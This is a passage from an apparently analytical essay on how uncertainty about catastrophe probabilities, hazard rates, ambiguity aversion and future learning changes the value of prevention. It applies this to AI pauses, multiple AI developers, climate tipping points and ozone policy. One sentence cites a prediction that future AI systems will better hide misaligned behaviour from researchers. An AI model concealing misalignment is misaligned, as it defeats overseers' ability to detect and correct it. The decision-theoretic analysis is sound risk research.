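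The guess that a pause would lower the risk from 40 to 20 per cent is consistent with a pause that halves the probability or one that divides the odds by about 2.7. A planner sure that the risk is 40 per cent doesn't need to know which is correct, because the pause removes 20 points either way. But suppose the planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 80 per cent. If the pause halves the probability, it still removes 20 points on average. If it divides the odds, it lowers the 80 per cent only to 60, so it removes 10 points on average. The second planner needs to know how well a pause would work if the risk were 80 per cent, and an estimate made for a risk of 40 per cent doesn't provide that.

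The amount of prevention already in place matters too, because the p in p(1 − p) is the danger that remains at the current level of effort. Suppose the original beliefs, a sure 10 per cent and equal chances of 0 and 20 per cent, describe the danger before any prevention, and that both planners have since cut the odds of catastrophe tenfold. The sure planner now faces a risk of 1.10 per cent, and the unsure one faces either 0 or 2.44 per cent, an average of 1.22. The marginal effect of more prevention is now 0.0109 for the sure planner and 0.0119 for the unsure one, which reverses their original order.

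The total benefit of the tenfold cut is still smaller for the unsure planner, at 8.8 points against 8.9. But the last unit of effort is worth slightly more to that planner, who has more danger left to remove. By our calculation, this can happen only after prevention has more than halved the odds of catastrophe. More uncertainty can therefore be a reason to do less when little has been done, and slightly more at the end of a large effort. If the world is either certainly safe or certainly doomed, extra effort has no effect, however much the planner has already done.

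### Hazards that persist

The catastrophe considered so far has one chance to happen. But many catastrophes, such as nuclear war or the loss of control over deployed AI systems, could happen in any year. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

If the hazard is known to be 2 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.98 to the power 50, or 36 per cent. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3.9 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of survival rises to 54 per cent, the average of 95 per cent under the low hazard and 14 per cent under the high one. Lowering the hazard from 2 to 0.1 per cent adds far more to the chance of survival than raising it to 3.9 per cent takes away, because survival is a convex function of the hazard.

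Both planners put the chance of catastrophe in the first year at 2 per cent. Their estimates later diverge because a long run of quiet years is unlikely if the hazard is high. After 50 quiet years, the unsure planner would be 87 per cent confident that the hazard was the low one, and would put the chance of catastrophe in the following year at only 0.58 per cent. The sure planner would still put it at 2 per cent.

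To see how this affects prevention, let m be the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−m). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses this formula in an economic model of AI in which safety knowledge cuts every later hazard by the same proportion. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. That chance corresponds to an m of about 1.39, and a 40 per cent chance corresponds to about 0.51.

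If prevention removes a share x of the cumulative hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−m(1−x)). At zero prevention, a small increase in x reduces it at the rate

m·e^(−m).

The second derivative of the marginal effect with respect to m is (m − 2)·e^(−m), so the effect is concave when m is below 2 and convex when m is above 2. When m is 2, the chance of catastrophe is 86 per cent. The values in the table are our own.

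| Belief about m | Average probability of catastrophe | Average marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Even odds of 0.5 and 1.5 | 59% | 0.32 |
| Certainly 4 | 98.2% | 0.073 |
| Even odds of 3 and 5 | 97.2% | 0.092 |

We can think of m as the number of fatal events we would expect over the period if the world could carry on after each one. When m is small, nearly every event that prevention removes would have been the only one. When m is 4, removing one event achieves little because another would probably have happened anyway. Uncertainty about m then makes prevention more valuable, because m might be only 3, where prevention is more likely to avert catastrophe. Similarly, a flood of 20 was certain to overwhelm the drainage channels, but a flood of 5 was not.

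This result arises because the event is fatal. If society recovered from each disaster and suffered the same loss every time, the expected total loss would be proportional to m, and a spread in m would not change the marginal benefit of prevention.

The table holds the average hazard fixed, but the average probability of catastrophe falls in both comparisons. To separate the effect of the spread from that of the lower average, we can compare each unsure planner with someone certain of the same overall probability. At 59 per cent, the marginal effect is 0.365 for the certain planner and 0.32 for the unsure one. At 97.2 per cent, it is 0.101 for the certain planner and 0.092 for the unsure one. The spread itself therefore lowers the value of prevention in both cases, and the increase from 0.073 to 0.092 comes entirely from the lower average probability.

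When no prevention is in place, uncertainty about the overall probability of catastrophe, p, lowers the expected marginal effect of prevention if the average p is held fixed, because that effect, −(1 − p)·ln(1 − p), is concave in p. It stays concave until prevention has removed half of the cumulative hazard. Beyond that point, uncertainty can raise the expected marginal effect when p is low. Two people can therefore disagree about whether uncertainty favours prevention simply because one holds the average hazard rate fixed and the other holds the average probability of catastrophe fixed.

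The length of the period also matters. Gan considers capping the total hazard from three AI companies at 0.0492 a month. Over one month, this gives a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, almost the same as the hazard itself, so the formula is nearly linear and uncertainty about the hazard makes little difference. If the hazard stayed at that level for 18 months, m would be about 0.89, the chance of catastrophe would be 59 per cent, and uncertainty about the hazard would make a noticeable difference.

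### Several developers with one unknown risk

Several developers working at the same time create the same problem as one danger that lasts several years. Suppose three companies each build an advanced AI system with probability p of causing a catastrophe. If the companies use similar methods, they may all face the same unknown p, because a technique that is unsafe for one will be unsafe for the others.

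Howard analysed a similar problem with nuclear power plants. He treated the plants as exchangeable, meaning that the planner has no reason to tell them apart in advance. The probability of a given number of failures among n plants then depends on the first n moments of the planner's beliefs about p, each plant's failure probability. These moments are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, so only the mean matters for a single plant, while the variance also matters for two.

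In the table, every company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the reason for the 10 per cent differs. We did the calculations ourselves, assuming that the companies' outcomes are independent once p is known.

| | p is 10% for all | p is 0 or 20%, the same for all | p is 0 or 20%, separately for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 27.1% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
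| Chance that all three systems fail | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Marginal effect of cutting every company's p | 0.243 | 0.192 | 0.243 |
| Risk removed if one company stops | 8.1 points | 6.4 points | 8.1 points |

Uncertainty has no effect when it is separate for each company, because the reduction of compound lotteries turns the uncertain probability of failure for each company into 10 per cent. The expected number of failures is 0.3 in every column, but when the companies share the same unknown p, more of the failures occur together, and the second and third do no further harm if the first was fatal.

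Clustering makes prevention less valuable for the same reason that a high cumulative hazard did. If p turns out to be 20 per cent, a company that stops may not prevent the catastrophe, because one of the others causes it instead. The gap grows with the number of companies. With ten companies, one company stopping reduces the risk by 3.9 percentage points if p is known to be 10 per cent, but by only 1.3 if all ten share the unknown p.

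A shared spread raises the marginal effect of cutting every company's p only when the number of companies times p is above 2, which corresponds to the threshold for m. With three companies, p must be above two thirds.

If systems share an unknown probability of failure, one failure is also evidence about the others, provided someone survives it. In our example, if one system fails and the world recovers, p must be 20 per cent, so the probability of failure for each remaining system doubles. Howard found that when each plant in a group has a low probability of failure, one failure can significantly raise the probability of a second. Similarly, unless you are certain that a coin is fair, seeing it land heads should make you think heads slightly more likely on the next toss.

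### When probability is related to severity

The baseline assumed a loss of known size. If the size is also unknown, the expected loss depends on whether the probable catastrophes are also the severe ones. Let L now be an uncertain loss, measured in utility, and suppose prevention removes a share x of p. The expected loss is (1 − x)·E[pL], so one more unit of x avoids E[pL]. By the definition of covariance,

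E[pL] = E[p]·E[L] + Cov(p, L).

If p and L are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the planner can multiply the two averages. Otherwise, the planner has to add the covariance to that product. The covariance is positive when high values of p tend to go with high values of L.

The covariance would be positive if more capable AI systems were both more likely to escape control and able to do more harm once they had. In Gan's model, more capable systems are more likely to escape. Suppose capability is equally likely to turn out low or high. With low capability, p is 5 per cent and the loss is 50. With high capability, p is 15 per cent and the loss is 150. Multiplying the averages gives 10 per cent of 100, or 10, but the true expected loss is 12.5 because the covariance adds 2.5.

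The covariance would be negative if the faults most likely to cause a loss were also the easiest to detect. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the misaligned behaviour that researchers have found so far as easy to detect, and predicts that later systems will hide it better. If obvious faults have a 15 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50, and hidden ones have a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 150, the covariance is −2.5 and the expected loss is only 7.5.

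The covariance also equals the correlation between p and L multiplied by their standard deviations. If the spread in p doubles while the correlation and the beliefs about L stay the same, the covariance doubles. A wider spread in p therefore raises the value of prevention when the correlation is positive and lowers it when the correlation is negative, even if the average probability and average severity stay the same. But the average harm, E[pL], does change, and a planner who had estimated it directly would describe the difference as a change in that average.

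### When probability is related to the cost of prevention

The cost of prevention may also be uncertain, but its covariance with p doesn't always matter. Suppose a risk-neutral planner commits to an amount of prevention and pays whatever it turns out to cost. The expected total is the expected cost plus the expected remaining harm. The planner can calculate each separately, so it makes no difference whether the cost tends to be high when p is high.

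The relation does matter when the planner commits to a budget, such as one year of delay, without knowing how much protection it will buy. Let b be the share of the danger that the budget removes. The average reduction in the probability of catastrophe is

E[pb] = E[p]·E[b] + Cov(p, b).

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a year's delay halves it. If it is hard, the probability is 35 per cent and a year's delay cuts it by only a tenth. The average probability is 20 per cent and the average cut is 30 per cent, and multiplying the two gives a reduction of 6 percentage points. The true average reduction is 3 points, because the delay removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is higher.

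The original post in the LessWrong discussion considers such a world, in which aligning highly capable AI would require a pause of 10 to 30 years. Its author considers 15 per cent a reasonable low estimate of the chance of this. The author recalls that Zac Hatfield-Dodds put the chance of needing ten years or more at about 5 per cent, and that both saw this number as a crux of their disagreement. If a problem takes a decade to solve, a year of delay may provide little protection, so a planner can't apply the estimated benefit of a short pause to the average danger across both worlds.

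The covariance can be positive if the danger is high because developers have neglected easy precautions. Suppose careful developers leave a 5 per cent danger, and another year's work would remove a tenth of it. Careless developers leave a 35 per cent danger, and the same year would remove half of it. The averages are the same as before, but the year now removes 9 points of risk on average instead of 3. To judge which case applies, a planner has to know why the danger might be high.

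## What if people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones?

Someone might be sure that the probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, or think it equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent. Under expected utility theory, both beliefs lead to the same choice, as long as prevention removes the same share of the danger whatever the probability is. Many people would still find the second belief more troubling. Preferring known probabilities to unknown ones with the same average is called ambiguity aversion.

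Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous in 1961 with examples about urns. In one version, an urn holds 120 balls: 40 are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, as if red were less likely than black. But they also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow", as if red were more likely than black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, one third for black and two thirds for "red or yellow". In another version, people would rather draw from an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls than from one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments that followed. The pattern is less reliable when people stand to lose money, and some experimenters have found that people then prefer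 unknown probabilities.

### Two models of ambiguity aversion

In the maxmin model, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, a planner considers a range of probabilities without weighing them against each other. She calculates each action's expected utility under every probability in the range, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model of 2005 is less extreme. The planner weights each candidate probability, as she would under expected utility, but before averaging she applies an increasing concave function φ to the expected utility under each candidate. Risk aversion makes her dislike a spread in outcomes, and the curvature of φ makes her also dislike a spread in expected utilities. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to expected utility.

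To see what this does to prevention, let survival be worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and let prevention remove a share x of the probability p at a cost c(x), measured in utility. Expected utility for a known p is

V(x, p) = 1 − p(1 − x) − c(x).

The planner maximises E[φ(V)], where E averages over her beliefs about p. The first-order condition is

c′(x) = E[φ′(V)·p] / E[φ′(V)].

The right-hand side is a weighted average of p. A high p means a low V, and φ′ is larger when V is low because φ is concave. High values of p therefore get extra weight, which puts the weighted average above the mean. So the planner takes more precaution than she would if she were certain that p equaled its mean.

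For a numerical solution, let c(x) = 0.2x² and φ(V) = −e^(−10V). With no prevention, this planner would consider a p equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent as bad as a p known to be 14.3 per cent. The table gives the best x for four beliefs about p, all with a mean of 10 per cent.

| Belief about p | Expected utility | Smooth model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
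| 90% chance of 8.9%, 10% chance of 20% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Even odds of 5 and 15% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Even odds of 0 and 20% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

When p is equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent, the smooth planner ends up giving the higher probability about 77 per cent of the weight. She chooses the same x as an expected-utility planner who put p at 15.5 per cent. Someone who saw only her choice couldn't tell whether she disliked the spread or had a higher average estimate.

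The maxmin planner responds only to the highest probability in the range. She takes the same amount of precaution whether she thinks there is a one-in-two or a one-in-ten chance that the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent, even though the first belief is an increase in risk over the second. If she can't rule out a probability of 40 per cent, she will remove the whole danger, however unlikely she thinks that probability is.

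In the smooth model, replacing a known p with any spread of possible values raises x, but widening that spread doesn't always raise x further. If φ has a positive third derivative, extra spread among low values of p can lower x. This exception is like the one for a prudent planner who pays for prevention out of the wealth at risk.

### Prevention that works equally well everywhere, or worst where it is needed

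Now suppose prevention subtracts the same amount x from every p, and no candidate p is so small that this would take it below zero. Expected utility is 1 − (p − x) − c(x), and the first-order condition becomes

E[φ′(V)]·(1 − c′(x)) = 0.

The best x satisfies c′(x) = 1 whatever the planner believes about p and however strongly she dislikes ambiguity. She still gives more weight to the bad cases, but another unit of prevention lowers p by the same amount in every case. A maxmin planner, who considers only the highest p, chooses the same x for the same reason.

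*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2013) gives the general rule for the smooth model. Ambiguity aversion raises effort if extra effort is worth more under the less favourable probabilities than under the more favourable ones, and lowers it if extra effort is worth less.

Ambiguity aversion can therefore discourage prevention that fails in the worst cases. In the alignment example, p was equally likely to be 1, 50 or 99 per cent, and research reduced it at the rate p(1 − p). An expected-utility planner put the marginal effect of research at 0.09. An ambiguity-averse planner with the φ used above, starting from no prevention, would value it at only 0.012, because she gives nearly all of the weight to the 99 per cent case, where research barely helps. But she would value a halt that removes the whole danger more than the expected-utility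 planner would, as if p were a sure 88 per cent instead of 50.

Alary and colleagues prove a more general version of the result about halting. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will always pay more to eliminate a risk than someone who is indifferent to it, because eliminating the risk also eliminates the ambiguity.

### Why self-protection may fall

Their main results concern measures that leave some risk in place. They assume that the planner doesn't know the probability of the loss but does know how likely each other outcome is if the loss doesn't happen. Ambiguity aversion then has the same effect as raising the probability of the loss above its mean.

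A higher probability of loss makes self-insurance more attractive, because it helps when the loss occurs. Suppose wealth is 20, the loss is 10, utility is logarithmic and the mean probability of loss is 10 per cent. An ambiguity-neutral person would pay about 0.18 for one more unit of wealth if the loss occurs. If ambiguity aversion makes her act as if the probability were 15 per cent, she would pay about 0.26.

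However, disliking unknown probabilities makes people willing to pay less for self-protection if, as Alary and colleagues also assume, effort lowers every candidate probability by the same amount and people become less risk averse as they get richer. Cutting the probability by one percentage point has the same benefit in utility whatever the probability was. But the planner would miss the money more after a loss, and her dislike of unknown probabilities leads her to give that case more weight. In the example, the most she would pay for the cut falls from 0.126 to 0.121.

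When prevention subtracts the same amount from every candidate probability, we found that ambiguity aversion has no effect, while Alary and colleagues found that it reduces prevention. The results differ because our cost, c(x), was a loss of utility that didn't depend on whether the catastrophe happened, whereas theirs comes out of the wealth that the loss threatens, so it weighs more when p is high. When prevention removes a share of p, ambiguity aversion increases prevention under both approaches, as Arthur Snow proved in 2011 for prevention paid out of wealth. The cost still weighs more when p is high, but the larger reduction in p outweighs it. If prevention instead spreads the candidate probabilities further apart, by lowering the small ones most, ambiguity aversion reduces it by more than in the equal-cut case.

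The fall in what the planner will pay also depends on money being worth more after the loss. After human extinction, money is worth nothing. If we set its marginal utility there to zero and keep the rest of the example, the planner will pay about 6 per cent more for the one-point cut, instead of 4 per cent less, because she gives less weight to the futures in which she would miss the money.

The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people take precautions. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers effort made before the uncertainty resolves, and derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises both self-insurance and self-protection. As with prudence under expected utility, paying early means the money doesn't come out of the wealth at risk.

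### Experts who disagree about a climate catastrophe

In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017) apply the smooth model to a planner who can cut emissions now to lower the chance of a catastrophe later, but who hears different probabilities from different experts. They measure the disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities. If that variance shrinks as emissions fall, cutting emissions reduces both the average danger and the ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse planner cuts more than an ambiguity-neutral one. This agrees with our worked cases, since removing a share of every p shrinks the variance and subtracting a constant leaves it unchanged.

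Variance can mislead here, though, as it did in ranking risks. Suppose three equally credible experts put p at 0, 10 and 20 per cent, and think that one more unit of effort would lower it by 0, 5 and 1 points. That unit would lower the variance slightly and the average p by 2 points. But a planner with our φ values it at only about 1.7 points, because most of the benefit comes if the middle expert is right, and she cares most about the worst case. Their condition therefore seems to need some restriction on how the experts' curves differ.

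Berger and colleagues took their data from 2007 interviews in which climate scientists gave the probability that the Atlantic's main heat-carrying current would collapse, for different amounts of warming by 2100. Of the 11 who answered, eight gave a probability above zero. At 2 °C of warming, four put it at 5 per cent or more. At 6 °C, two put it at 90 per cent while others still put it at zero. The scientists disagreed less at lower levels of warming, which gives an ambiguity-averse planner a reason to cut emissions further.

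They also looked for an effect that doesn't depend on shrinking disagreement. In their model, people pay for emission cuts in an earlier period, so a planner whose ambiguity aversion weakens as her prospects improve will cut more even when disagreement stays constant. To isolate this effect, they used hypothetical experts whose probabilities fell by equal amounts. The effect was visible only at very high levels of ambiguity aversion. How experts disagree mattered much more than whether the planner's aversion weakens as her prospects improve.

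Finally, they added the collapse to DICE, with a permanent loss of 20 per cent of GDP after 2100. They used separate parameters for aversion to risk and aversion to disagreement among models, so the planner is ambiguity averse only when aversion to disagreement is larger. The table shows some of their results, with our description of the planner in the second column.

| Aversion to risk / to model disagreement | Attitude to ambiguity | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of CO2 |
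|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe in the model | – | 0% | $17.7 |
| 0 / 0 | Neutral | 13.4% | $20.4 |
| 1 / 1 | Neutral | 15.3% | $20.8 |
| 1 / 10 | Averse | 18.8% | $21.5 |
| 10 / 10 | Neutral | 42.4% | $27.0 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty justifies significantly more abatement. On these figures, ambiguity aversion accounts for a modest part of the increase. Adding the catastrophe raises the price by $2.70 for a planner with no aversion to either kind of uncertainty, because expected damage is higher. Raising ambiguity aversion from 1 to 10 then adds $0.70 when risk aversion is 1. The price in the table is highest for a planner who is very averse to risk but treats disagreement among experts like any other risk.

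The effect grows quickly with the size of the loss. With risk aversion at 4, raising aversion to disagreement from 0 to 10 increased abatement by 1.3 per cent for a catastrophe costing 10 per cent of GDP, by 8.1 per cent for one costing 20 per cent, and by 19.8 per cent for one costing 30 per cent. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that few estimates of aversion to disagreement exist.

### Should a regulator be ambiguity averse?

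People's dislike of unknown probabilities doesn't settle whether a regulator should share it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that the typical choices in Ellsberg's experiments are mistakes. They consider a choice rational if people would stand by it after someone explained its implications. They think ambiguity aversion (the dislike of unknown probabilities) fails this test when people make decisions in stages.

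With a prize of 10, a maxmin planner facing the urn with 40 black balls values a bet on "red or yellow" at 6.67 and one on "black or yellow" at 3.33, so she plans to take the first. Now suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she has to commit. If it isn't yellow, the chance of black is between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between zero and two thirds. Judging by the worst case again, she then prefers black. The news would in effect leave her with the bet on "black or yellow", which she values at only 3.33 today. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 3.33 not to hear the news. If she doesn't, she may pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "red or yellow", switch when she hears the news, and end up worse off in every case than if she had taken "black or yellow" for free.

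For a regulator, this would mean paying to avoid the results of a safety test. Some theorists have tried to fix the model by changing how people in it update their beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff propose that the planner discard any candidate probabilities that would make her change her original plan. In the urn example, she would discard those that put the chance of red below one sixth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs would then depend on her plan, when only the facts should change them.

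One explanation of Ellsberg's choices is that people apply a sensible habit in the wrong setting. In ordinary life, someone offering a bet with unknown odds may know more about them or be able to manipulate them, so it makes sense to be wary. The contents of an experimenter's urn don't change in response to the bet. By this argument, a regulator has no reason to be extra wary of a natural hazard, but may have one when a company chooses which evidence about its own product to disclose. Expected utility theory can account for that wariness, because the company's silence is evidence that the danger is higher.

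In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) disagree with Al-Najjar and Weinstein. Leonard Savage's axioms, the usual foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities, require beliefs to be consistent but not to be supported by evidence. A person who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom. Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs also need justification, and that when evidence is missing, it can be more rational to admit this than to pick a probability and act as if it were known.

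Their main example is a health official who must decide whether to give babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths but may cause others, with unknown probabilities of each. They don't think it would be rational to base the decision on an arbitrary probability. The official could instead follow a default, such as common medical practice, or compare the worst cases. They accept that neither approach is perfectly rational, since a default favours the status quo and the worst-case rule violates one of Savage's axioms. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice.

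The demand for justification is a strong argument against false precision, but it also applies to the worst-case rule. That rule needs a range of probabilities, and the top of the range can be as arbitrary as a single estimate. In the worked example, raising the top from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the best amount of prevention. The smooth model needs a weight for every candidate probability and a choice of φ. A regulator who adopts either model still has to defend numbers for which there is little evidence, and might do better to publish how the decision changes as those numbers vary.

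### When the benefits forgone are unknown too

In the vaccine example, both options can be ambiguous. Suppose the official thinks that between 10 and 50 babies will die without the vaccine and between 20 and 45 with it. The worst-case rule favours the vaccine. If the upper figure with the vaccine were 55, the rule would favour withholding it. Calling one option precautionary doesn't help the official choose, because either could lead to more deaths than the other.

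We can also make the cost of prevention uncertain in the worked model. Delaying a technology, for instance, gives up benefits that nobody can yet measure. Let the cost be bx², where b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 whatever p is, so its average is still 0.2. Let p again be equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent. An expected-utility planner still chooses an x of 0.25. The smooth planner now gives extra weight to a high cost as well as to a high danger, and her best x falls from 0.39 to 0.33. The maxmin planner assumes the worst about both and chooses 0.25, half of what she chose when the cost was known. If b could be as high as 0.6, she would choose 0.17, less than the expected-utility planner would.

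Doubt about whether protection will work can have a similar effect. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that ambiguity aversion lowers the amount of insurance customers want when they don't know the chance that the insurer will fail to pay. Alary and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Gollier that ambiguity aversion can raise an investor's demand for a risky asset whose odds are unknown, so it doesn't always make people avoid an uncertain technology.

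## What if some of the uncertainty will be resolved later?

So far, the planner has usually had to act on today's beliefs. But people often expect to learn more, because a test is under way or because it will become clear over time whether the danger is real. A planner may then want to put off anything irreversible until they know more. "More uncertainty" can therefore mean either that today's beliefs are more spread out or that the planner expects to learn more before the next decision.

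Suppose a planner is deciding whether to deploy a technology that is worth 10 to society and that nobody can withdraw once it is released. The expected harm is 9. If she waits one period, any gain is multiplied by 0.9. The table gives the value of each option when the harm is equally likely to be 8 or 10, and when it is equally likely to be 0 or 18.

| | Deploy now | Wait, with no news | Wait and learn the harm |
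|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 8 or 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm of 0 or 18 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

If no news is coming, the wider spread makes no difference. Deploying gains 1 on average in both rows, and waiting only delays that gain.

If the planner will learn the size of the harm by waiting, she can then deploy only if the benefit is larger. In the first row, she would gain 2 if the harm is 8 and break even if it is 10. That averages 1, or 0.9 after discounting, so she should deploy now. In the second row, she would gain 10 if there is no harm and keep the technology off the market otherwise. That averages 5, or 4.5 after discounting, so she should wait.

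Waiting therefore makes sense only if the possible harms are spread widely enough and she might learn more about the harm. In the first row, learning more wouldn't help, because nothing she could discover would make her regret having deployed. If the harm is equally likely to be a certain distance above or below 9, waiting is better only when that distance is more than about 1.2.

A wider spread makes waiting more valuable because the informed planner's payoff, the larger of 10 − θ and zero, is convex in the harm θ, while the payoff from deploying now, 10 − θ, is linear.

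### Better information spreads out tomorrow's estimates

Tests are rarely perfect. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 18, and a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The planner's expected harm is 3.6 after a reassuring result and 14.4 after a worrying one. The two results are equally likely, so her revised estimates average 9, the same as her estimate today. The average revised estimate has to equal today's estimate for any test, because if she expected the result to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

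| Information | Tomorrow's estimate of the harm | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.9 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 3.6 or 14.4 | 2.88 |
| A perfect test | 0 or 18 | 4.5 |

Today's beliefs about the harm are the same in all three rows, but each row's estimate for tomorrow is a mean-preserving spread of the one above it. Better information therefore makes tomorrow's estimate riskier, in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, without making the harm itself riskier. In this example, waiting is the better choice if the test is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, so even a weak test can be worth waiting for.

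The spread in a planner's beliefs today limits how much her estimate of the harm can change later. The true harm equals the revised estimate plus an error that averages zero whatever the estimate is, so by the noise definition the harm is at least as spread out as the revised estimate. A planner who is more uncertain today therefore has more to learn, but she may be no more likely to learn it.

A risk-neutral planner like this one needs only the average harm, but other decisions depend on the whole distribution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, use a more general definition of better information, from the statistician David Blackwell. One source is better than another if it gives a higher average for every convex function of the revised probabilities. They describe this as a mean-preserving spread in the set of distributions, so two societies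 can face exactly the same risk today and differ only in what their scientists will find out.

### The irreversibility effect

Two articles established that expecting to learn more can be a reason to avoid irreversible choices. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of wild land whose value if preserved was uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if she is risk neutral. In the example with a harm of 0 or 18, she would compare the benefit of 10 with the average harm of 9 and deploy.

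Economists call the additional value of the flexible choice its option value, or quasi-option value. They call the resulting bias towards flexibility the irreversibility effect. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, uses this effect to distinguish prevention from precaution. He defines prevention as managing a risk whose probabilities are fixed, and precaution as a temporary measure until scientists know more.

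Treich's example is the ozone layer. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol to cut the responsible gases until 1987. Treich accepts that cutting emissions in 1974 would probably have cost far more than the expected benefit, but he objects that this comparison leaves out the irreversibility of the damage and the knowledge still to come.

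Prevention can be irreversible too. Suppose a barrier costs 9 and will prevent a harm that is some way off and equally likely to be 0 or 20 in present value. Building it now gains 1 on average. Waiting a period to learn the size of the harm, and building only if it is 20, gains 5.95 on average. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on this problem in climate policy, where a country that has invested in pollution control can't quickly get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. The irreversibility effect favours precaution only if the harm is harder to reverse than the spending that prevents it.

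### When people can learn only by using the technology

The argument for waiting also assumes that the planner will learn about the harm even if nobody uses the technology. Suppose there are two periods, and each period of use brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of either 0 or 18. The table compares deploying in the first period with waiting until the second. In one row the planner learns the harm after the first period whether or not she deploys, and in the other she learns it only by deploying.

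| | Nobody can withdraw it | The planner can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| She learns the harm either way | Now 1.9, wait 4.5 | Now 5.5, wait 4.5 |
| She learns only by deploying | Now 1.9, wait 0.9 | Now 5.5, wait 0.9 |

Waiting is best only when the planner can't withdraw the technology but can learn about it without deploying it. If she can withdraw it and can learn about it only by using it, she should deploy now, because she would learn nothing by waiting. She gains 1 on average in the first period, then continues unless there is harm.

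In that case, a wider spread favours faster deployment. If the possible harms were closer together, at 8 or 10, deploying now would be worth 1.9 instead of 5.5. Uncertainty can also justify deploying something whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. If a planner is sure that the harm is 12 a period, she should never deploy. But if she thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 24, she expects to lose 2 in the first period but to gain 4.5 from what she learns.

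This argument works only if the harm from using the technology in the first period is bearable and shows up by the end of that period. A trial doesn't help if the harm takes decades to appear, or if nobody survives to withdraw the technology.

### Epstein's condition

In both examples the planner deploys fully or not at all. When she can choose any amount of prevention, a theorem Larry Epstein published in 1980 gives the general test. It uses the marginal benefit of prevention today, assuming that tomorrow's choice will be the best one for tomorrow's beliefs. If this marginal benefit is convex in tomorrow's revised probabilities, better information raises prevention today or leaves it unchanged, and if it is concave, better information lowers prevention today.

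This is the test from the sea wall and drainage examples, with probabilities in place of θ. We can check it on the irreversible deployment. Let M be tomorrow's estimate of the harm. The benefit of holding back one unit today is

0.9·max(10 − M, 0) − (10 − M).

The first term is what the planner gains by keeping the choice open, and the second is what she gives up by not deploying. The sum is convex in M, so better information leads her to hold back at least as much.

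In most problems the condition is harder to check, because the revised probabilities affect both the weight each outcome gets and tomorrow's best choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that Epstein's theorem covers more problems than economists had recognised. But the irreversibility effect fails when people are reluctant to let consumption vary over time (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution). With constant relative risk aversion γ, this elasticity is 1/γ, so the effect fails when γ is high.

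### Does expected scientific progress justify earlier prevention?

Gollier and colleagues asked whether this theory supports the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and colleagues compared a society that expects scientific progress with one that faces the same risk and expects none, to see which should do more now to prevent harm.

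In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction k of the first period's consumption stays in the environment, so exposure in the second period is C = kc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure does damage θ, which people suffer only in the second period. Between the two periods, scientists publish a finding about θ, and people then choose c₂. Total expected utility is

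u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − θC)].

Because c₂ equals C − kc₁, we can rewrite the second period's consumption as

(1 − θ)C − kc₁.

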